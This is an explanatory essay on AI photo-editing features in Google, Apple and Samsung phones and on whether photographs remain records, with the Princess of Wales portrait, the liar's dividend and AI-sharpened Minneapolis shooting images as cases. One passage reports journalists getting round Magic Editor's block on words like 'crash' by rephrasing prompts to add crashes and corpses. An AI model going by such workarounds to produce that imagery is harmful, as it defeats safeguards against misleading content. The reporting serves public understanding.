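The Pixel 10 and 11 can also make these composites automatically. Kellen's advice on turning this off implied it is on by default, but Google's *Get a great photo every time with Top Shot* explains how to turn it on, so the default may vary.

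Add Me puts the person taking a group photo into the picture. That person photographs the group, then swaps places with someone who takes a second shot, and the software aligns and merges the two. Android Authority's *Pixel 10's Add Me camera trick is getting a paw-some upgrade* (2025) reports that the feature now handles larger groups and pets. Everyone in the final picture stood in that place, but not at the same time. Neither original shot shows the whole group, so going back to one doesn't help much.

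Magic Editor goes much further, letting users erase people, move or enlarge them, widen the frame, or select an area and type what should appear there. In 2025 Google added editing by request, which lets users type or say what they want changed. One of Google's suggested requests is "remove the glare, brighten the photo and add clouds to the sky". The first two changes bring out what the camera recorded, though removing glare may involve some guessing, while the third adds clouds that were not there. Someone who asks for all three at once may not think of them as different kinds of change.

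The phone shows the new image beside the original, as Engadget's *All the new AI features coming to the Pixel 10 phones* describes, and the owner can undo the latest edit or build on it. Fisher (2024), in *More transparency for AI edits in Google Photos*, announced that Google Photos would show the use of generative AI alongside details such as the file name and location. Someone who scrolls past an edited picture without opening these details sees what looks like an ordinary photograph.

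### Apple's and Samsung's tools

Apple released its current tools with iOS 27 in autumn 2026, though the oldest, Clean Up, dates from 2024. The user taps, circles or scribbles over an object, and the app removes it and invents what was behind it. Nield (2026) notes in *3 useful ways AI can improve your photos in iOS 27* that this works better against a blue sky than a busy road. According to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*, the new version can reconstruct more complicated backgrounds. This makes the pictures look better, but it also removes a clue that they were edited, since people can often spot a clumsy fill.

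Extend widens a picture beyond its original edges, for example to straighten a horizon without cropping off somebody's feet. Apple limits it to 25% and allows it only once per picture. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27's new AI features in Photos* describes the limit as 25% on each side, but quotes Apple's camera chief, Jon McCormack, as saying that the frame can become 25% bigger. The difference matters. If the app adds a quarter of the original width or height on every side, the picture becomes 1.5 times as wide and as tall, and the invented share is

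$$1 - \frac{1}{1.5^2} \approx 56\%.$$

If fully extending a picture makes the whole frame 25% wider and taller, 36% of the result is generated. No camera recorded that part, even though the original is untouched in the middle.

Spatial Reframing shows the scene from a slightly different position. The owner drags the picture, and the view shifts as if the camera had moved. When a real camera moves sideways, near things shift across the picture more than distant ones. The shift in pixels is roughly

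$$s = \frac{f\,b}{Z},$$

where $b$ is how far the camera moves, $Z$ is the distance to the object, and $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels, about 3,000 for a typical phone. If the camera moves 10 centimetres, a child two metres away shifts by 150 pixels and the trees 20 metres behind her by 15. This uncovers a strip of background 135 pixels wide that she had been hiding.

To change a photograph's perspective, Apple's iOS 27 tool has to estimate how far away everything was, move the recorded pixels to match, and generate any part of the scene the camera didn't capture. Apple (2026) says the tool generates new content only where the perspective has shifted. Even so, the position of a child against the trees in the edited photograph is an estimate of how they would look from a viewpoint where nobody stood. Engadget's *iOS 27 gets new AI photo editing tools* (2026) reports that the tool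 works on any photograph, including those taken without depth information.

All three tools save the edit over the picture in the owner's library. The phone keeps the earlier version, which Nield explains can be restored with a menu command called Revert to Original. Years later, the owner sees the edited picture first but can still undo the edit, while a grandparent who received only the edited picture can't. Apple also adds a watermark to these edits, which viewers need special software to detect.

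| Tool | What the camera recorded | What the software invents | Getting the original back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Take | Every face, at different moments | Perhaps small patches at the joins | The source shots stay in the library |
| Add Me | Every person, at different moments | Perhaps small patches at the joins | No single shot shows the whole group |
| Magic Editor and editing by request | Whatever the edit leaves alone | Fills, new objects, skies and edges | The app shows it beside a requested edit |
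| Clean Up | Everything except the erased area | The background behind the erased object | Revert to Original |
| Extend | The middle of the picture | The new edges | Revert to Original |
| Spatial Reframing | Most of the scene, from another position | The areas that the new viewpoint uncovers | Revert to Original |

Samsung's equivalent, Generative Edit, arrived with the Galaxy S24 in 2024 and is closer to Google's approach than to Apple's. *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers*, a June 2026 interview with McCormack, mentions that Samsung's and Google's phones can erase people, move them and add new objects. When a person is moved, the camera did capture the person, but the software has to invent the ground where they stood. Image Sensors World (2024) reports that Samsung adds a watermark and changes the file's metadata, so its edits at least started out labelled.

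### A group portrait of a moment that never happened

Suppose the family from the lake meets for the grandmother's 80th birthday. Six people line up, and the father takes three pictures, two seconds apart. In the first, his daughter is smiling but the grandmother has her eyes shut. In the second, the cousin is grinning at the camera and the daughter is scowling because the cousin has just whispered something rude to her. In the third, the grandmother is beaming, the cousin has turned away and the daughter is close to tears.

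Best Take offers the daughter's face from the first picture, the cousin's from the second and the grandmother's from the third. The father accepts, and in the edited picture everyone is smiling at the camera. Each smile is real, but the daughter smiled before the insult and the cousin grinned because of it, so the two of them were never smiling at the same time.

A little arithmetic shows why the feature is so useful. Suppose each of the six people looks good in half of all shots, independently of the others. The chance that a particular shot works for everyone is 1 in 64, and the chance that at least one of three does is about 5%. Best Take only needs each person to look good in at least one of the three, and the chance of that is

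$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{8}\right)^6 \approx 45\%.$$

People's smiles are not independent, since people laugh at the same joke, but the software can still easily produce a picture that would otherwise take a lot of luck.

Lillian Chen, a product manager for Google Photos, told Onyeukwu that the result feels true to people's memories because the shots come from "essentially the same moment". This is a good defence of removing a blink, which lasts a fraction of a second. Nobody at the party noticed it, so removing it brings the picture closer to what the guests saw. The defence is weak for the birthday picture because the mood changed within two seconds.

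A group portrait records more than separate portraits of the same people would, because it shows who was looking at whom and who was laughing when somebody else was not. Best Take loses this information, most often when people's expressions differ. A daughter who was insulted just before the picture was taken may remember it anyway, but a younger brother who sees the picture on the wall has no reason to think anything happened.

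### What the companies think a photograph is

Reynolds, who leads Google's Pixel camera team, has argued most openly for editing photographs to match people's memories. In a 2024 interview for Inverse's *"Beyond Physics." How Google Pushes Phone Photography Past Its Limits*, he said "Your memories are your reality" and that people shown a photograph that didn't match their memory would say it wasn't real. He described Google's work since the Pixel 6 as a shift from processing images to creating them. He wanted the camera to produce "the moment in time that you wanted and remembered and was real".

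The father wanted a picture of a happy party, he may remember a happy party, and the party was happy for part of the time. The edit is easy to defend when the wish, the memory and the event all agree. When they don't, Best Take still looks for smiles and eyes turned to the lens, so it doesn't directly follow any of the three. The software has no access to what anyone remembers. People don't always edit to match their memories either, even when they have the choice, and few of the requests in the Sydney study by Wu and colleagues had that purpose.

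The following January, in WBUR's *Does a picture prove anything anymore?* (2025), Reynolds gave the example of a holiday-morning photograph with a forgotten coffee mug on the windowsill. He remembers joy and family, not the mug, so removing it makes the picture better match his memory. The journalist Allison Johnson, who had tried the tools on family pictures, told the programme that she happily erased snot from her three-year-old's nose. She also removed the other tourists from a picture of a waterfall in Iceland, but said that "it just looks like the rapture happened" and that it no longer took her back to the day.

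Reynolds replied that a honeymoon couple might have felt alone at the waterfall, and that a photograph is a story people tell others. Both are describing remembered feelings, and they disagree because those feelings were different. That supports leaving the choice to the owner, but not the stronger claim that memory is the standard for what is real, since people's memories can shift towards the pictures they see.

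Reynolds also told Inverse that putting all the editing in cameras was "not ideal anymore", because people want to press the button themselves. Google's later phones have moved partly the other way, and can make group composites and other edits automatically.

Magic Editor can also make pictures that match nobody's memory. Johnson and her colleagues at *The Verge* used the version that takes typed instructions to add car crashes, smoking bombs and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses to ordinary photographs. The software blocked obvious words such as "crash", so they described the scenes differently. Reynolds replied that the drug paraphernalia in one of their examples could just as well be for somebody's prescribed injections, and that a picture's meaning depends on context. This argument is reasonable for syringes, though it does not extend to corpses. A more recent feature suggests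 how far Google has moved from treating photographs as records. *Google Photos now lets you capture photos instantly for AI edits* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people can take a new picture inside the app's AI tools, an option Google recommends for anyone who needs a "quick or temporary input".

Apple has publicly taken the opposite position. Craig Federighi, its head of software, said in 2024 that the company wanted to provide "accurate information, not fantasy". PetaPixel's *Apple Wants to Keep Smartphone Photos True to Real Life* (2024) reports his account of an internal debate over whether to make it easy to remove a water bottle that had been in the scene. Apple decided to allow it because, he said, demand was very high and removing such details did not "fundamentally change the meaning" of a picture. BGR quotes him calling this a "small step".

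Two years later Apple had taken several more. McCormack still holds that "A photograph is of something that actually happened" and speaks of "authentic journalism to your own life". Apple's editing limits partly reflect this view. The Photos app doesn't let users remove the main subject of a picture or alter that person's face, and it restricts invented content to the background. Google's editor has no comparable rule about adding things to a scene.

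But McCormack also said of the edited examples that "There was nothing that became fake about it", which is wrong if a third or more of a picture can be new. A newspaper would not normally print a news photograph with a bystander removed and invented scenery around the edges. Apple's rule also treats the background as less important than the subject. That is often true on the day, but a family may later care more about the old car behind the child, or an uncle at the edge of the frame who has since died. In the MIT experiment, edits to surroundings also misled people, so inventing background details is not safe.

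The restraint also applies to only one of Apple's apps. Image Playground, its image generator, can make photorealistic pictures as of iOS 27. Apple marks them with the same kind of hidden watermark it uses for photo edits.

"There is no real picture, full stop," Samsung's Patrick Chomet said in an interview quoted in PetaPixel's *Samsung Argues That There is 'No Such Thing as a Real Picture'* (2024). His reason was that a phone uses AI for zoom, focus and much else. This is the extreme form of the defence that every photograph is processed, and it also leaves out how much the result depends on the scene.

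Chomet did not stick to his own slogan. In the same interview he distinguished customers who want to capture a moment as accurately and completely as possible from those who want to make something new. A picture can be more or less accurate only if there is something for it to be accurate about. Samsung's watermark on generative edits also makes sense only if those edits differ from the phone's other processing. This distinction is more useful than the slogan, although he counted erasing shadows and reflections as part of capturing the moment accurately, even when the shadows were in the original scene.

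Of the three companies, Apple sets the limits that best protect a photograph as a record, though Google is more candid about what these tools are for. McCormack came close to Google's view when he said that Apple wanted people to "preserve their memories, but also perfect them at the same time". Those aims conflict, because the part of a memory that someone changes to perfect it is no longer preserved.

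### How many people use the tools, and who notices

The available figures are better evidence of how many people could use these tools than of how many do. WBUR cites a report that Google shipped about 10 million Pixel phones in 2023. More people than that can use Magic Editor, because Google opened it in 2024 to anyone who uses Google Photos, including on an iPhone. Nield reports that iOS 27 had reached millions of iPhones by October 2026, though only recent models can run its AI tools. Federighi gave no number for the demand he described.

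People may also have a tool on their phone and not use it. In June 2026, an Android Authority reviewer wrote in *I've had the Pixel 10 for 10 months, and I'm still confused* that she had taken more than 4,000 photographs and videos with the phone and never knowingly got an automatic Best Take. None of the colleagues she asked had seen one.

People are poor at spotting edits. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (2017), Nightingale, Wade and Watson showed volunteers photographs of everyday scenes, some altered with ordinary software. The volunteers recognised about 60% of the altered photographs, when guessing would have given 50%. Those who correctly identified a photograph as altered often could not point to what had changed. They did better when an edit had changed more of the picture's pixels, so the removal of a small object, such as a mug, may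 be harder to notice.

Newer tools have not made altered images easier to spot. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca et al., 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people who played an online game of distinguishing real photographs from AI-generated or AI-modified images. Players were right 62% of the time. They did best with portraits and worst with landscapes and city scenes. The game did not test phone edits, but the results suggest that people would notice an invented face more easily than an invented background.

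In both studies, people knew that some of the pictures were fake and were looking for them. Someone leafing through a family album isn't looking for fakes, so they will probably miss more of them. But they may also notice edits that a stranger would miss, such as a window added to a kitchen they know.

Even the photographer can be unsure whether a picture shows a real moment. On a few occasions, the Android Authority reviewer took two pictures of herself and her husband and found a third in her library that she did not remember taking. Her husband's head was at a different angle than in the first picture, and her smile was slightly narrower than in the second. She suspected a composite, but the file's record listed no edits, and the phone might have saved another frame. She examined the faces closely and asked Google, which did not answer, and she still could not tell whether the moment had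 happened.

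## The Princess of Wales's edited family portrait

In March 2024, doubts about the Princess of Wales's family portrait became international news because the family was royal and news agencies had distributed the picture worldwide.

Catherine, Princess of Wales, often called Kate Middleton, had abdominal surgery on 16 January 2024. The public had not seen her at an official event since Christmas Day, and her office at Kensington Palace said it would give updates only when it had significant news. Rumours about her health spread on social media, and the palace hoped a new portrait would calm them.

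### From Mother's Day to the cancer video

On Sunday 10 March, Mother's Day in Britain, the palace released a picture of the princess smiling with her three children and credited it to Prince William. Action News Jax reports that the picture went online at 9 a.m. and that questions about it grew during the day. The BBC's *Princess of Wales* lists the flaws. Part of the cuff of Princess Charlotte's jumper was missing, and her mother's zip did not line up. The princess's right hand was blurry although Prince Louis's jumper was sharp, and there was a green smudge by Charlotte's knee where the paving should have been grey.

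Within hours the Associated Press (AP) issued a "kill order" asking clients to remove the picture from their platforms (Putterman, 2024, *Princess Kate's altered photo*). Getty, Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) also withdrew it that day. AP objected that the source had manipulated the picture, and pointed to the alignment of Charlotte's left hand. Nobody was suggesting that the picture was fake, according to Melley and Lawless (2024, *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo*). AFP's global news director, Phil Chetwynd, said in remarks carried by the NZ Herald that the agencies had asked the palace for the original and killed the picture when they got no reply.

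The next day the princess apologised for any confusion and wrote that "like many amateur photographers, I do occasionally experiment with editing". She did not say what she had changed, and the palace refused to release the original. Nieman Lab said that even a video of her reading the latest headlines "would likely be written off as a deepfake".

On 22 March the palace released a genuine video in which the princess announced that she had cancer and had begun chemotherapy. People on several social networks called it a deepfake because her wedding ring seemed to vanish. Full Fact's *Kate's wedding ring does not vanish in video explaining cancer diagnosis* explains that the ring blurs as she moves her hand, and seems to disappear only in poor copies, slowed-down versions and some stills. BBC Studios confirmed that it had filmed the message at Windsor, and the Press and Journal reported that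 BBC Studios was understood to have made no edits.

Other people took Getty's note marking the video as a handout to be a sign of forgery. Such notes are common, according to 404 Media's *The Editor's Note on Kate Middleton Cancer Announcement Video*. The deepfake claims were still circulating on 1 April, when France 24 published *Debunking claims that Kate Middleton's cancer reveal video is AI-generated* (2024).

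### Photoshop, with no sign of generative AI

According to file data reported in *Kate Middleton photo controversy* (Kindelan, 2024), the portrait came from a Canon 5D Mark IV camera, not a phone. The data also show that someone processed the picture in Adobe Photoshop at 9:54 p.m. on 8 March and again at 9:39 the next morning, but not what they changed.

Hany Farid, an expert on image analysis at the University of California, Berkeley, found no evidence that AI had generated the picture or that someone had added the princess's face afterwards. He thought the most likely explanation was either clumsy retouching, perhaps to remove a stain from a sweater, or a blend of several shots to get one in which everybody was smiling. Blending would have produced much the same kind of picture as Google's Best Take. Farid suggested that the camera might have blended the shots, but since the picture was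 taken with a Canon, it seems more likely that a person did it in Photoshop.

Nothing indicates that any part of the portrait was AI-generated, and older editing tools can produce flaws like these. A small AI-generated patch is still possible, because Photoshop already offered generative fill when the portrait was edited.

### A family picture under newsroom rules

News agencies forbid edits that many families make casually. Colford quotes AP's code in *AP reacts to alteration of photo*: "No element should be digitally added to or subtracted from any photograph". AP ended its ties with a freelance photographer, Narciso Contreras, because he had removed a video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian fighter taking cover. Anyone with a recent iPhone can use Clean Up to remove an object from a holiday picture.

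The version of the Associated Press code that Poynter (2011) published allows cropping, conversion to black and white, and modest adjustments of tone and colour. It allows cloning, which copies one part of a picture over another, only to remove dust and scratches. The agency has since also banned using generative AI to add or remove anything. CBS News quotes a similar rule, "no additions or deletions", from the Reuters handbook. Arthur Edwards, who photographs the royal family for *The Sun*, told the BBC that photographers may not even correct red eyes.

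These rules apply even to changes that usually don't matter, such as removing a stain from a sweater. An editor looking at a finished picture often can't tell what somebody removed, and so can't judge whether it was important. With all such changes banned, the editor doesn't have to take the photographer's word for it.

The edit would probably have done no harm if the princess had sent the portrait only to the children's grandparents. But the palace gave it to agencies that promise their clients unaltered pictures, and people were examining it for evidence of her health. If the picture combined several shots, it was weak evidence of how she looked at any one moment.

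The discovery made newsrooms more cautious about other pictures. Chetwynd told E! News, in *Kensington Palace is no longer a trusted source*, that AFP would still consider the palace's pictures but check them more closely. He said AFP killed a picture for manipulation perhaps once a year, and that earlier cases had come from the North Korean and Iranian news agencies. CNN began reviewing every picture the palace had previously supplied. PetaPixel's *Photo Agencies Compare Royal Family to North Korea After Kate Editing Scandal* (2024) reports that AFP also told its staff to be more vigilant with other trusted sources.

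Some of this caution was reasonable. Someone who learns that a source has edited one picture should think it more likely that the source has edited others. This also changes how much a small oddity seems to prove:

$$\text{odds of a fake after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{oddity} \mid \text{fake})}{P(\text{oddity} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

Suppose a viewer thinks a ring is ten times as likely to vanish in a fake video as in a genuine one. If they initially thought there was a 1% chance that a palace video was fake, seeing the ring vanish would raise that to about 9%. If the portrait had already raised their suspicion to 20%, seeing the ring vanish would raise it to about 71%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the viewer's main mistake is assuming the factor of ten, because low-quality copies of genuine videos often blur a moving hand.

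### The liar's dividend

The suspicion that harmed the princess, who was telling the truth in the video, can also help someone who is lying. When people know that fakes are common, a liar can benefit by calling a genuine recording fake. Chesney and Citron (2019) called this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. They argued that it grows as efforts to teach people about deepfakes succeed, because people who have learned to doubt recordings will more easily believe such a denial.

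Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this prediction in *The Liar's Dividend*. Between February 2021 and November 2022, they ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. Of the participants, 11,820 read about it and 3,467 watched a video.

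In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw an invented statement calling the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then rated their willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each statement raised support, compared with silence, in the first experiment and an exact repeat of it. Schiff and colleagues regard 0.2 standard deviations, the unit used in the table, as a medium effect.

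| What the politician said | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Politicians who falsely claimed that a scandal report was fake kept more support when the report was written, but mostly not when it was a video. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who saw a false denial, 32% to 34% said this. Even supporters of the opposing party became somewhat less hostile after a denial.

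It is less clear whether fear of fakes caused the gain. In a separate experiment with written reports, claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but it was not clearly more effective than a denial that did not mention misinformation. Politicians denied scandals long before deepfakes existed, so part of this dividend may predate them.

It is also uncertain whether the denials changed what people believed. When participants in the last experiment were asked directly whether the politician had "really said" the words, 44% agreed if the politician had stayed silent, and about 36% agreed after either denial. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no clear change. Some participants may have supported the politician more without believing the denial, perhaps because they liked someone who fought back.

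The failure of denials against video is reassuring, but the test was not quite even. A politician facing a written report only had to deny it, while one facing a video had to claim it was a deepfake. The data are also old. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in the repeat, and the one denial that worked against video came in the repeat. However, the repeat took place just after an election, and strong party feeling may explain the result instead. The experiments did not test still photographs, which people may trust less than video now that phones can change what a photograph shows.

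### Cries of "fake" in 2026

In October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he did not identify the images. Some may well have been fake, but nobody can check his accusation without knowing which ones he meant, and it casts doubt on genuine footage of the same riots.

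People can also doubt genuine recordings when the doubt does not benefit the person shown, as happened to the princess. The Greek journalist Kostas Vlachakis, in *«Είναι AI»* (2026), mentions the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu as another person whose real videos people have dismissed as AI. Schiff and colleagues recount that in Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president as healthy was a deepfake helped to spur an unsuccessful coup.

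People may base these judgements on the source more than on the picture. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on an AI-generated recording about Sudan's military leader, General al-Burhan. Distrust of the source appeared in 37% of the comments, while only 10.3% mentioned AI. The commenters often correctly rejected the recording, but they did so mostly because it conflicted with their politics. The same habit would lead them to reject a genuine recording that conflicted with their politics.

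A false claim that evidence is fake can help the person making it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, describes a hypothetical commander who says that somebody cloned his voice in a video of an unlawful order. The claim takes him almost no effort to make, but the other side may have to spend time and money answering it.

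### Whether wider suspicion is healthy

Some of this suspicion is justified, because a public that believed every picture would be easier to deceive. Farid now estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. Suspicious readers also noticed real flaws in the royal portrait after several agencies had distributed it.

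Suspicion helps only if people doubt fakes more than genuine pictures. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested this in two experiments published in 2022, which Schiff and colleagues cite. Warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to call real political videos fake, but no better at spotting manipulated ones. The problem could easily be as bad for edited photographs, which people identify only slightly better than chance.

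Schiff and colleagues found that a politician's false denial did not measurably lower participants' trust in the media compared with silence. However, only 23% to 33% of the participants who saw no response trusted the media to begin with, and each person saw only one or two such denials. Years of hearing them could have a larger effect.

The harm a general warning does depends on how common fakes are. Suppose the warning makes people reject an extra 10% of all pictures, real and fake alike. If half of the pictures are fake, people reject one more real picture for each extra fake they catch. If only 1 in 100 is fake, they reject 99 more real pictures for each extra fake. The same warning could therefore be useful on a social media feed full of fakes and harmful for pictures from a careful news agency.

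It is better to suspect a particular picture and then check it. Full Fact looked at sharper copies of the cancer video and asked BBC Studios who had filmed it, which was enough to answer the claim about the ring. The agencies tried to check the portrait by asking for the original, but the palace never provided it.

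## AI-sharpened bystander photographs from Minneapolis

Federal agents killed two American citizens in Minneapolis in January 2026, and bystanders' videos of both shootings were online the same day. Originals were therefore available for comparison, whereas the agencies that withdrew the royal portrait had none. But one video showed a masked agent, and another was too blurry to show clearly what was happening around a man's hands. People used AI tools to fill in the missing details, and the results spread alongside the real footage.

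### A face drawn over a mask

On 7 January an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot 37-year-old Renee Nicole Good as she started to drive away from agents who had approached her vehicle. Users of the social network X then uploaded images of the masked agent and asked the network's chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) traced the pictures to a single bystander's video but could not determine who had posted them first. The pictures were inconsistent. In one the man pointed with one hand and held a phone in the other, and in another he was smiling. *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting* (Duke, 2026) found that no recording showed the agent without his mask before or after the shooting.

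The name Steve Grove spread along with the face. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), many people then turned their anger on at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and says he has never been to Minnesota. Strangers attacked him on Facebook, and Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. The other was Steve Grove, the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign.

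Nobody has established where the name came from. Tuquero noticed that the shop owner, Grove, resembles the man in the generated pictures, though Grove pointed out that he has 20 inches of hair. Somebody may have started from the face and found him, or the name may have come first and the resemblance made it more convincing.

Reporters identified the agent without seeing his face. Vice President JD Vance and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem both mentioned that a car had dragged him the previous June. The details Vance gave matched a federal court filing that named the officer as Jonathan Ross, and several news organisations published that name. Her department refused to confirm it.

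### The frame shown in the Senate

On 24 January federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The altered picture of his death was made from a frame 63 seconds into a bystander's video, probably filmed by a woman in a pink coat who appears in other footage of the scene. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti*, laid the picture over the original frame, which is dark and very blurry. The AI version is crisp, but the kneeling agent has no head and no hands. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding ring, appears where his head should be, and a boot has turned into a chunk of ice.

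It is unclear who made the picture. Briceño (2026), in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*, found that it carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, which means somebody had created or edited it with Google's Gemini. A retired general, Raymond Thomas, posted it on X on 25 January without a caption. The former Sky News presenter Kay Burley also shared it. When someone told her it was AI-generated, she replied that there was a "difference between photo and image", according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026).

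People on opposite sides of the argument over Pretti's killing found support in the AI-sharpened picture. Some thought it showed a gun in his right hand, which would have fitted the government's claim that he was a threat. *'Misrepresent reality'* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026) reports that verified footage showed he was holding a phone. Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, displayed the picture on the Senate floor to condemn the killing. He called it "necessary to appreciate the horror of that moment", according to the transcript published with Grabien's *Dem Sen. Durbin Used a Fake, AI Generated Image*.

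On 30 January Durbin's office admitted the mistake, saying staff had used a picture that was circulating widely online without realising that somebody had "slightly edited" it. "Slightly edited" fairly describes the general shapes, which match the video, but not the fine detail, which is all the sharpening added. Eleven days later, somebody held up the same picture at a House hearing while Representative Bennie Thompson criticised Noem, according to *Top Dem Uses Fabricated AI Photo Of ICE* (2026), an article on the conservative site The Federalist. The authentic videos supported both politicians' case better, and the headless agent in the edited picture gave their opponents something false to point to.

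### The suspect in the Kirk killing

Something similar had happened four months earlier, after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was shot dead at a Utah university on 10 September 2025. The FBI released two blurry photographs of a person of interest and asked the public to identify him. Peters (2025) reported that X users replied with sharpened versions almost immediately.

The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one of them as a "much clearer image of the suspect", with Grok's watermark still on it, according to PolitiFact. It later added that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced. DW compared it with the FBI's photograph and found a watch that was not in the original, a meaningless symbol on the cap and a distorted flag on the shirt. Another user asked Grok for better quality and got a picture of a man who looked like Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. CBS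 News found an enhanced picture in which the man looked much older than the 22-year-old suspect police arrested.

These pictures could have done a different kind of damage from those in Minneapolis, because the police were relying on strangers to recognise a face. Anyone who had studied the older man might have walked past the suspect. The article *Computer, Enhance* describes how, after the arrest, conspiracy theorists took the difference between the generated face and the suspect's real one as proof that something was wrong with the case.

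### Many faces for the same pixels

To enlarge a photograph, software has to produce more pixels than the camera recorded. In the simplest case it replaces one pixel with a square of four. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and if the recorded pixel has a brightness of 120, the four new ones only have to average 120:

$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{4} = 120$$

Four equal greys satisfy this, and might be smooth skin. A square with 60 on the left and 180 on the right in each row also satisfies it, and makes a vertical edge, perhaps the side of a nose. Turning that square on its side gives a horizontal edge, perhaps an eyelid. About 11 million combinations of whole numbers fit. A face 20 pixels wide and 20 high has 400 pixels, and the software has to pick a combination for each one.

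Most combinations would look like random speckle, and a model that has learned what faces look like avoids those. But a great many faces are still possible, and the model returns only one.

A mask hides more than blur does, because a blurred pixel still depends on the skin it came from. If the agent in Minneapolis had had a scar on his chin, the video would have looked the same. A model can guess some things from the eyes and forehead, such as a rough age, but that isn't enough to identify someone. Hany Farid, the image analyst who examined the royal portrait, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details", and that a picture can therefore be clear but useless for identifying anyone.

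Suppose, generously, that the visible features of the masked agent would fit only one man in 1,000. The United States has about 130 million men, so about 130,000 of them would fit. Even if the model happened to draw one of those men perfectly, the chance that he was the agent would be about 1 in 130,000.

The generated face will still look like some real person. If one man in 100,000 resembles it closely enough to fool a stranger, 1,300 American men do, and a few angry people searching online could mistake any one of them for the man in the photograph.

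Some kinds of enhancement are still useful. Brightening a dark frame makes recorded differences easier to see, and merging neighbouring frames of a video can recover real detail. But neither method can recover the part of a face hidden by a mask. Courts also have to distinguish between recovering recorded detail and adding detail that was never recorded, as in the American case of *Washington v. Puloka*, in which the defence offered an AI-enhanced video.

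### Rini's backstop

People learn about most public events from what others say. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings help keep these reports truthful in two ways. First, they can correct a false statement after someone has made it. Richard Nixon denied for months that he knew about the Watergate cover-up, until a tape from his own office showed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the investigation. The second way, which Rini thinks is more important, doesn't require anyone to play a recording. People who know that a camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it carefully, even if they are not especially honest.

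She calls this support an "epistemic backstop" and thinks it depends on recordings being a different kind of evidence from testimony. If fakes become common, a recording will be only as trustworthy as the person who supplies it, and can no longer settle a dispute between witnesses. She mainly fears that people will stop trusting genuine recordings, and that speakers will become careless because they can always call a recording fake (the liar's dividend). She is less worried that people will believe fakes.

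An obvious objection is that people have been able to fake photographs for more than a century and still trust one another. Rini's most interesting answer is that video has been making up for the weakness of photographs. When a still picture looks odd, people ask to see the video, and if they can't trust that either, they have nothing else to check.

### Habgood-Coote's reply

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, denies that recordings ever worked as Rini describes. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it to have followed good rules, rather than trusting a particular person. He thinks recordings likewise deserve trust when photographers and editors follow suitable norms and others punish those who don't. In his view, fakes weaken this practice but don't fundamentally change it, and people were already breaking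 its norms in other ways, such as by showing real videos out of context.

His evidence is historical. After the fall of the Paris Commune in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert sold montages of the Commune's supposed crimes, made with actors and pasted-on heads. American newspapers altered pictures so routinely that in 1898 the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". News photographers, not cameras, ended this by gradually building a profession that claimed to report facts and in which "faker" became an insult.

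He also questions whether testimony needs a special kind of backstop. People can check several witnesses against one another, so video could still be useful even if it became just another form of testimony. The paper's weakest claim is that convincing fakes take skill, many images and a lot of computing power, since by January 2026 a user could change a face by typing a request to a chatbot.

### Several cameras on one street

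The Pretti case supports Rini's view that recordings can correct testimony. The Department of Homeland Security said that Pretti had approached officers with a handgun and that they had fired in self-defence. Noem reportedly said he had been "brandishing" it. Videos from several angles showed him holding a phone before agents tackled him, and an agent in a grey coat taking his gun before the shooting began. Local authorities also denied Noem's account. The altered still image didn't prevent this correction, and fact-checkers exposed the alteration by going back to the video, as Rini would expect.

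The case supports Rini's claim about restraint less strongly. Agents shot Pretti during protests, where officials could expect people to be filming, but the officials still gave an account that the footage contradicted. They may have believed it at the time, and Rini accepts that the fear of being recorded does not always prevent false statements. One case also can't show how often it does, because nobody can count the false statements that officials decided not to make.

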